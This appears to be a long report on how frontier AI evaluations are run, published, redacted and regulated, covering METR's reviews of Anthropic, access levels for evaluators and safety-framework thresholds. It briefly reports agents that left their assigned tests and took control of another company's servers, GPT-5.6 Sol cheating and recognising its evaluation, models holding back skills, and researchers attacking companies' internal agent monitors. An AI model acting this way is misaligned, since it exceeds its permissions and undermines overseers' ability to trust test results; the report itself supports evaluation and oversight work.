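Cyberattack tests are safest when sealed off from the internet, but their scores may then understate a model's abilities because real attackers can go online. Evaluators can put copies of manuals and common software inside the test environment, but they can't anticipate everything an attacker might look up. A low score from a sealed test therefore needs a larger safety margin than the same score from a test with internet access.

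Evaluators could also make a simulated network more realistic without connecting it to the internet. They could add live defenders, fill the network with ordinary traffic or make the agent find its own way in. None of these changes would expose anyone outside the test to harm. They would probably lower scores, whereas internet access would tend to raise them, so a sealed range without defenders can either overstate or understate an agent's ability to carry out a real attack.

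The July incident shows how little of agents' abilities a score can capture. Agents that could not solve their assigned tasks found previously unknown flaws in real software, divided up the work and gained control of servers at another company. If ExploitGym had been perfectly sealed, OpenAI would have recorded only that the agents failed their tasks.

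## Deciding what to publish

After a test, the evaluators and the developer must decide how much of it to share. They could publish everything, including the model's full transcripts, or only a sentence stating that the risk is low. The choice is hard because the details that let an outsider check a test would often also help a criminal or a competitor.

### What publication gains and risks

If a report gives enough detail, outsiders can find mistakes in a test, and other developers can run it on their own models and compare the scores. Publishing results also gives governments and the public time to prepare. For instance, if a report shows that models will soon find software flaws on a large scale, software companies can start fixing their products before criminals have such a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) adds that good evidence guards against too much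 caution as well as too little. It says this evidence is especially important for open-weight models, because a developer often cannot reverse the release.

But publishing can also spread information hazards, which are true information that could help someone cause harm. A test may contain this information directly, for example in the correct answer to a question about growing a virus. A report that only points people towards a useful model or a promising method is an attention hazard.

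Publishing a test can also spoil it through contamination, where the questions and answers end up in the training data of later models. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a 200-question test. If it has memorised the answers to 20 published questions, it will score about 64%, and if it has memorised all 200, it will score 100%. On an ordinary benchmark, the only harm is an inflated score, but on a test of hazardous knowledge, a model that has memorised every answer has also learned 80 hazardous answers it didn't know before. Evaluators who have kept some questions private can check for contamination by comparing scores on the public and private questions, as ARC Prize does.

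Even a published description of the scoring can affect later results, as ExploitGym's did in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Christiano's case for openness

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) makes the best-known argument for sharing capability information. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, wrote it at the request of ARC Evals but spoke only for himself. ARC Evals had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without releasing transcripts or details of the agents. Christiano argued that it should eventually share much more, including tasks, results and discussions of what agents do well and badly.

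Christiano's main reason is that people who underestimate AI prepare badly for it. A developer that thinks its model is weak will spend too little on protecting the weights, and a government that thinks so will see no need to act. He thought a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

The drawback of publishing is that companies may invest more once they see what models can do, or may use the results to improve their models faster. Christiano expected this effect to be modest because the people pushing AI forward already know its abilities well, so published results mostly inform everyone else. He also thought that faster progress in 2023 would use up easy improvements and so slow progress later. He guessed that if better agents brought AI forward by one day, this later slowdown would recover half a day. He valued a later day about twice as much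 for safety, because researchers could then study powerful systems directly, so the half day recovered would offset the day lost. But his range for the time recovered was zero to 0.9 days, so the net effect ranged from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8.

Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. The figure isn't based on data, and it mainly concerns the risk of AI systems taking over, not of people misusing them. It therefore doesn't justify publishing the answers to a virology test. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and the attack on Hugging Face are also strong evidence against one of his supporting arguments, that agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI and might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared.

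The rest of his case doesn't depend on agents being safe. It is most convincing for scores and plain descriptions of what models can do, since rival researchers can find out most of this themselves. It is much less convincing for details of how a company trains its models, which rivals cannot observe.

### What a misuser would learn

A published detail is dangerous only if misusers could not learn it by trying a released model. Anyone who knows a test's subject can put its questions to a public model, so a transcript of that model's ordinary answers usually adds little. But beginners often can't tell which answers are right, so a transcript graded by virologists could be more useful to an attacker than the model itself. Transcripts from helpful-only or unreleased models also provide new information, because attackers can't produce them themselves.

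The table gives rough ratings for five things that evaluators might release.

| What they release | Value to a reviewer | New help to a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Low alone, because the test may be easy or badly run | Low, though it may show which model to try |
| Task description | High, because it shows whether the test fits the threat | Usually low, but higher if it identifies an overlooked route to harm |
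| Questions with answers | High, because reviewers can find errors | High for weapons knowledge, low for harmless proxies |
| Transcripts | Very high, because they reveal cheating, refusals and misunderstandings | Low for harmless tasks, high for a working attack or expert-marked answers |
| Elicitation recipe | High, because it shows how hard the testers tried | Low for standard methods, high for a new way to remove refusals |

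Elicitation recipes vary the most in how risky they are to publish. Any competent programmer would try a standard scaffold and repeated attempts, so publishing them adds little risk. A new way to strip refusals from an open-weight model is much riskier to publish, since people could use it the same day.

The danger of publishing can also fade, so evaluators can sometimes release later what they have to withhold at first. For example, a transcript in which an agent breaks into a widely used program is very hazardous while the flaw it exploits is unpatched, but much less so once most users have installed the fix.

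### Publishing part of a test

A developer can publish a small random sample of tasks with transcripts and keep the rest private. Even 20 questions are often enough to expose a badly made test. If 10% of the questions in a large test are faulty, the sample has about an 88% chance of containing at least one of them. If only 2% are faulty, the chance drops to about a third. In biology, though, the developer has to remove the hazardous questions before drawing the sample, and those may matter most for the safety decision. Reviewers also have to trust that the developer didn't pick the questions that make the test look best.

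Sharing the whole test privately with governments, other developers and outside evaluators avoids both problems. It also lets one company run another's test, so their scores are comparable. But each recipient is another possible source of leaks. For example, a bug in METR's transcript viewer exposed unpublished data. Everyone else must also trust that the recipients are competent and free to report what they find.

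According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR's June 2025 note *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* proposed several tiers of disclosure, including to government bodies, outside researchers and trusted intermediaries. METR also acknowledged that disclosure could give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks. A private tier reduces that incentive because a worrying result doesn't immediately make the news.

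Evaluators can publish harmless proxies in full, as METR could with a task about speeding up a small training run, so outsiders can check every detail. But a proxy is less closely connected to the feared harm than a direct test, which makes a good score harder to interpret. Full publication adds to this problem because the task is more likely to end up in models' training data.

If none of this is possible, the developer can publish a summary and say what it left out. Readers then know where the gaps are, but they cannot judge whether the missing material supports the summary.

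### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM, a reporting standard for biological and chemical benchmarks, to make these gaps easier to see. They wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and they think it would be relatively easy to extend to cybersecurity or AI research. STREAM covers only the quality of the report, so a poor test with a complete report would do well.

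When publishing an evaluation, the developer should first explain which capability and threat model the test concerns. It should also state which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, because otherwise it could describe almost any score as reassuring. The developer should also include an example question with a response.

The report should also include the number of questions, their format, the scoring method, and how the testers wrote the marking criteria and checked their quality. If people mark the answers, readers need to know who they are, how they work and how often they agree. If a model marks them, the developer should identify it, describe any modifications and the marking process, and state whether anyone compared its marks with those of people or other automatic markers. These details can change what a score means. For example, OpenAI tested o3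 on a version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, that the company had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The change may well have improved the test, but outsiders can't interpret such scores properly without knowing exactly what changed.

STREAM requires testers to report the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, any adjustments they made for those safeguards, and, in sufficient detail, how they elicited the model's performance. Without this requirement, a company might report only scores that the model's refusals had lowered.

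The developer should report representative figures, such as the mean and the maximum, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. It should also report results under other test conditions, such as without a particular tool.

A report that compares a model with a human baseline should describe who took part, how the testers recruited them, how well they did, how their test differed from the model's, and what the testers did to help them perform well. Without these details, "above human average" could mean better than first-year students or better than specialists. If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why and offer another comparison.

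The remaining items concern interpretation, and a developer can answer them once for several tests. It should connect its overall conclusion to the evidence, state what would disprove that conclusion, and disclose whether it registered those conditions in advance. It should also predict the near-term performance of future models, describe any notable disagreements, and report how much time staff had to interpret the results before release. That time can be very informative, as it was in METR's hurried evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

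Very little on this list would help an attacker, though the example question and the elicitation method are the most obvious exceptions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as an AI security institute, and publish a statement from that party. Developers may do this for any item if they reasonably believe that publishing it would be against the public interest.

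A developer can reasonably withhold sensitive details and have a third party issue a statement about the hidden work, but it could abuse this arrangement by calling embarrassing details sensitive. The third party's statement is much more useful if it judges whether the hidden work was adequate than if it only confirms that the work exists.

### Redactions in METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and the redactions have become much more important over time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might undermine people's work in ways that lead to catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of the report and asked it to comment publicly on what the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons were right, whether they struck a fair balance with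 the public interest, and whether the hidden material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were small and covered how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each one in the public text. METR found them reasonable but asked for a summary of the evidence against a dramatic jump in capability between models. The final report disclosed that METR had received an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, but did not give the estimate.

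METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined five redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR pointed out that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that part of one passage could have been made public with little downside. The redacted information did not greatly affect METR's conclusions. In its report on rogue deployments at four companies, METR was also able to state that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

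METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they hid.

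METR also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions a greater loss to the public, which can't hear from other experts who might have read the evidence differently. If the evidence had one obvious meaning, a trusted reader could report it.

The subject probably explains much of the change. Much of the evidence about sabotage comes from tests of a model's behaviour, which a company can often publish safely. But evidence about the speed of its research includes trade secrets. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training metrics, the computing power used in each area and benchmark scores for internal models. Anthropic had faced the same problem when it attributed a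 jump in the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview to human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article in a forecasting newsletter, quotes the company's admission that its most direct evidence was "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly".

Commercial secrecy protects profits, but it can also protect the public, because publishing details that speed up rivals leaves everyone less time to prepare safeguards. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is withholding details for profit or for safety, since either motive could produce the same redactions.

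Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends the general approach. The company says some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. In November, the public got the conclusions but little of the best evidence. METR was still free to disagree with the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, says that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed one of its early warning thresholds.

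Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of the access. He wants Congress to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators could then check the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors, provided they kept it confidential and had staff who could interpret it.

### Secrecy in the US testing framework

Private sharing with a government works best if the government is open about its own process. The legal publication Lawfare wrote in October that a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

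Officials have good reasons to keep some parts of government testing secret, such as questions based on classified knowledge of weapons. Those reasons don't apply to basic facts about who runs the tests, what they cover and what happens if a model does badly. A company's assurance that the government has seen its model would be little comfort to critics who can't find out what the government looked for.

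### Can secrecy hide weak testing?

Companies in other industries have hidden or manipulated safety evidence. McCaslin and colleagues point out that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that an AI company might call information hazardous when it is only embarrassing.

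METR's reviews provide some evidence that withholding details can hide weak work. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, which drew on a survey of staff. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. According to METR's updated review, Anthropic had put the survey questions in a non-public supplement, although they seem unlikely to help an attacker.

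METR learned of another problem only through private correspondence. Anthropic had reported results from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic later told METR that the experiments had methodological flaws and that Opus 4.6 would probably do worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more likely to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

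A count of redactions would not reveal either fault, because a developer has nothing to redact if it never wrote the flaw into its report. METR assessed the passages that Anthropic had removed from its report, but not whether the company should have included what it disclosed only in correspondence.

The wording of a public report can also hide uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording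 matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, even though disclosing it would hardly have helped rivals build better models.

These cases don't establish that Anthropic redacted anything to hide a bad test. METR found the redactions in both sabotage reports justified on balance, and it was able to publish the faults it discovered. Anthropic cited danger to the public for only one of the five redactions in March, and said it made the November ones because the information would help competitors. The suspicion therefore applies more to redactions made for commercial confidentiality than to those made because of information hazards, at least at Anthropic. The closest case involving a real hazard is Anthropic's 2025 bioweapons trial, where Ho and Berg could not even find out the range of possible scores.

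Readers can use STREAM to judge such cases without seeing the dangerous material. If a company withholds its virology questions but reports how many there were, who marked the answers, how many times it ran the test and how experts did, it can credibly claim to be protecting the public. A company that leaves out those facts as well is withholding information that is almost useless to an attacker.

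## Shared tools, outside access and legal rules

Even when two companies report their evaluations completely, their results aren't comparable if they ran different tests under the same name. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) graded three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. Together, the reports covered three versions of LAB-Bench: one with three of its parts, one with four, and one with a single part that OpenAI had changed to open-ended questions. They also covered two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, one in which the model picks a single answer and one in which it may have to pick several.

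Evaluators, companies and governments can standardise this work at five layers:

- A task format is a common way of writing down a task, so that another team can run it.
- Running software gives the task to a model, carries out the model's actions and records the result.
- Access rules state what outside evaluators may see, and for how long.
- Reporting standards such as STREAM list what a published result should include.
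- Legal duties state who must test, who must report and what happens if they don't.

Agreement on one part of testing does not guarantee agreement on the others. For example, two teams can run the same software with different questions, and a law can require a report on tests that nobody has standardised.

### METR's task standard and Inspect

METR published its Task Standard in early 2024 so that one team's tasks would run on another team's computers. A task in this format is a short Python program that installs the files the agent needs, provides the instructions, specifies whether the agent may use the internet, and contains the code that scores the agent's answer. A laboratory with a different agent could run the task without asking METR how to set it up. But the standard did not fix the agent, token budget or number of attempts.

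Inspect, AISI's open-source framework, also covers the running of the test. A typical run works like this:

1. Inspect takes a sample from a dataset. The sample contains the instructions and usually the correct answer.
2. If the agent needs a computer, Inspect starts a sandbox, usually an isolated container on the tester's machine.
3. The solver, which can be a single prompt or a full scaffold, sends the instructions to the model. When the model asks to use a tool, Inspect runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output.
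4. This continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time, messages or tokens.
5. The scorer marks the answer by comparing text, running a program or asking another model to grade it.
6. Inspect saves a log of the messages, tool calls and scores, which reviewers can search for cheating or refusals.

In Inspect, a tester can switch to another model by changing one setting, which makes it easy to compare models under the same conditions. But the tester chooses the prompts, tools, limits and scorer, so two teams can get very different scores from the same model. The tester also decides whether the sandbox can reach the internet, so Inspect cannot prevent the kind of configuration mistake that let Claude models attack real organisations.

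METR has switched to Inspect, a framework it describes as widely adopted. Other evaluators who know Inspect can now read METR's logs and reuse its tasks with little extra work.

### What institutes and companies have agreed on

The closest American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The two institutes have tested models together, including OpenAI's o1 in 2024. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have also given both institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. Through this cooperation, the institutes share access and some methods, but they have no common pass mark.

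An international network of such institutes, launched in November 2024, runs joint tests. In the first exercise, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. Later exercises added more languages and then agents, including on cybersecurity tasks. The exercises mainly help the institutes find out why their results differ, and do not commit any member to running a particular test before a model's release.

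Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. It publishes guidance on evaluations, and its members have agreed to share some information about threats and vulnerabilities. It has helped companies use the same terms, but each company still chooses its own tests and thresholds.

NIST's voluntary draft guidance on misuse risk, AI 800-1, recommends that developers work out how someone might misuse a model and measure that risk before release. In 2024 METR asked for fuller guidance on elicitation and robust safeguards. Without detail on elicitation, two developers could follow the same guidance and make very different efforts to find a model's best performance. NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* describes the initiative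 as covering agents' security, identity and ability to work together. Its standards will be voluntary, and its guidance is still being developed.

Evaluators have begun to set their own conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard lists "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess what the evaluation covers. It also recommends giving evaluators, where relevant, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities.

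### Three levels of access

AEF-1 does not specify which kind of access each test needs. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed a more specific scheme that separates time, access to the model and information about the model, then combines them into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 adds (grey-box) | AL3 adds (white-box) |
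|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers, written reasoning, helpful-only versions, versions from during training, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, control of sampling, token probabilities, filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to filters |
| Information | System prompt, tools, sensitive topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, safeguard design | Methods of internal tests, technical settings of the released model | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, scaffold design |
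| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes an input, and gradients show how its output would change if someone adjusted its weights. Both can help a tester find abilities that never show up in the model's answers.

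Token probabilities are useful for measuring rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every thousand attempts on average, a tester who can only ask questions has a 37% chance of not seeing it in a thousand attempts. If the tester can also see the probability of every possible next token, they can calculate how likely that exact answer is without waiting for it to appear. This works only for answers the tester can write down in advance, so ordinary testing is still needed.

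If a model has learned to hold back a skill, a little fine-tuning on similar tasks may bring it out, whereas better prompts might not.

More access also creates more risk. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out parts of a model's hidden design, and an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with remote access that keeps the weights on their own servers, temporary accounts, and rules that limit each evaluator to what the job requires. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies. But companies need staff to run these protections. Anthropic now applies extra security practices wherever partners run cyber evaluations with their own agents or test environments.

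Outside evaluators have often lacked time more than any other resource. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, far less than even the lowest access level calls for. Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, and of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. They relied on public information, so they may have missed private arrangements.

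### Recent cases on the scale

When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it had ten business days of access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model on the developer's servers. That is black-box access for half the time AL1 requires. METR's model access was closer to AL1 when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, because it could use the version with fewer restrictions and read the model's raw reasoning. It also received a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding scaffold and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

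Anthropic went much further on 15 October 2026, when it announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. This arrangement is close to AL3 or beyond it on information and time. Its place on the model scale depends on whether the internal tools let METR examine activations and gradients.

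The scale does not fully fit this arrangement because Charnock and colleagues designed it for testing a model, while an embedded team can also study the company. In September, METR had API access to Claude Mythos 5.2 and some information from Anthropic, which let it judge how well the model did research tasks. METR's later assessment drew on much more internal information, and METR refers readers to it for a broader view of automation at Anthropic. The extra access also let METR judge whether Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for automated research, which a five-task test could not have settled.

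Some risks are visible only from inside a company. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, also successfully. Testing only the models would not have exposed these weaknesses.

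But a good assessment needs more than access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Nobody outside the company can repeat an embedded team's work, even if the team's judgement is excellent.

### Who pays and who can edit

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its evaluations or risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free model access and tokens. METR raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need fees from developers, but it still needs developers' permission to test unreleased models. It conducted 12 of its 15 listed model evaluations in partnership with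 the developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can test because their weights are public.

Other evaluators do take money. Anthropic named Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September. According to The Next Web, Anthropic pays Faculty and said in the same announcement that this is not how such work should be funded. A month later Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Its arrangement with Faculty seems to conflict with that principle, unless the fee is a small part of the firm's income.

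Control over what an evaluator publishes matters at least as much as payment. For Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

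Anthropic gave up its veto in the October agreement. It can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. But the terms of METR's November assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR did that work between August and October, so it may have started under older terms. The next assessment will be a better test of how narrow the new categories are.

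Not all companies started from this position. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over publication on 5 October, weeks after promising evaluators the freedom to work as they chose. Reuters cited two people who knew about the talks. They said the companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and that the ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators. Anthropic replied that its established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that new firms need its approval to publish reports until they know its models better. OpenAI said it seeks only to remove secret details, not to approve entire reports.

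Some critics think METR could not act as a check on Anthropic even if its work were unrestricted. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, too close to the company socially and unable to stay if Anthropic wants it to leave. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

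METR's record partly eases this concern. In its October review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", which a captive evaluator would be unlikely to write. Still, a good record doesn't prevent a company from revoking access. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR itself has not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

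### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

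The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. OpenAI has good reason to control access to secrets that METR doesn't need. But if employees believe they could be fired for answering an evaluator honestly, the evaluator will learn less, whatever its contract allows. A written list of what staff may share would reduce that fear and make real breaches easier to identify.

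### Duties to test and duties to report

Most of the new rules require companies to report on their safety work, and few require a particular test.

| Rule | Testing | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Required for the most capable models, with outside evaluators in many cases | Risk and incident reports to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | No set tests | Published framework, incidents within 15 days |
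| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No set tests | Published framework, incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Similar to California and New York |
| US executive order (June 2026) | Voluntary government access up to 30 days before release | No general public report |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Shared alerts about serious incidents |

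The EU's rules come closest to a duty to test for dangerous capabilities. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signatories must give evaluators "appropriate" access, and the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Under the Code, appropriate access may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3.

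That match is their own interpretation, and they note that meeting best practice may not be enough to comply. METR's ten days with Opus 5.5 therefore look short by the Code's standard, but that doesn't prove a breach, because Anthropic also did its own testing and worked with other evaluators.

California and New York rely on publicity instead. Both states require developers to publish a safety framework, and California also requires them to summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. This puts pressure on companies to test but lets them choose the tests. The payments news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so bad publicity may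 be the stronger deterrent.

Illinois goes further by requiring an annual outside audit. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the requirement as the first in any state. But an auditor can check that a company followed its own procedures without testing a model. If those procedures call for a weak test, the company could pass the audit and still miss a dangerous capability.

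The 30 days allowed under the federal framework are about 21 working days, close to the EU's minimum. The framework is formally voluntary, and the executive order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. After Anthropic's withdrawal, other companies may not feel free to refuse a test.

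International promises are even looser. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Companies have also signed a White House accord in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Neither document includes a test that a model has to pass.

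### The risks of a single common test

A law could fill this gap by requiring every developer to run the same test. Governments could then compare models directly, and companies could not choose the test that made them look best. But developers would have a strong financial reason to train for the test. ARC Prize believes frontier models have already learned its first two puzzle formats in training, even though much less was at stake.

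Models might also learn to recognise a widely used test and behave well only while taking it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation.

Institutes that share a test also share its blind spots. Suppose two institutes each build a test that misses a certain dangerous capability 20% of the time. If the tests' mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if the institutes share a test that lacks the right kind of task, running it twice will hardly help. The same applies to shared contractors, as the incidents involving the testing company Irregular showed.

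These problems apply mostly to shared questions rather than shared tools. A standard log format or a guaranteed 20 days of access gives a developer nothing to train on, and makes it easier for evaluators to check one another's work. But a bug in shared software can affect everyone who uses it, so important results need checking with a second setup.

Governments could get some of the benefits of both approaches by using a small, secret set of common tasks to compare models and letting evaluators design the rest of their tests. Someone would have to maintain the common set. When METR updated its time-horizon suite after less than a year, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks and revised 53 others, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or models could easily cheat.

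## From test results to decisions about a model

Each developer decides in its own safety framework the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. No law or international agreement sets such a score.

A framework consists mainly of if-then rules. The company sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to seriously help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and then tests whether a new model falls below it. If the model reaches the threshold, the company needs stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous biology questions and tighter security for the weights. A cautious company also adds these safeguards when its testers can't tell whether the model has reached the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by SaferAI, argues that thresholds should include a safety margin, because abilities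 can appear unexpectedly. It also recommends that companies commit to pausing if they cannot make the required safeguards work.

A developer can set several thresholds for one danger. Anthropic has two for biological and chemical weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and the second concerns novel weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had the abilities described in CB-1 but not those in CB-2.

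### Three companies' thresholds for AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but the thresholds measure different things. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions in Anthropic's latest policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have changed the wording of their thresholds since 2025.

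| Company | Date of text | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Capabilities are improving, or the company expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason |
| OpenAI, "High" | April 2025 | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
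| OpenAI, "Critical" | April 2025 | The model can fully automate AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | 2025 | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, automation | 2025 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost |

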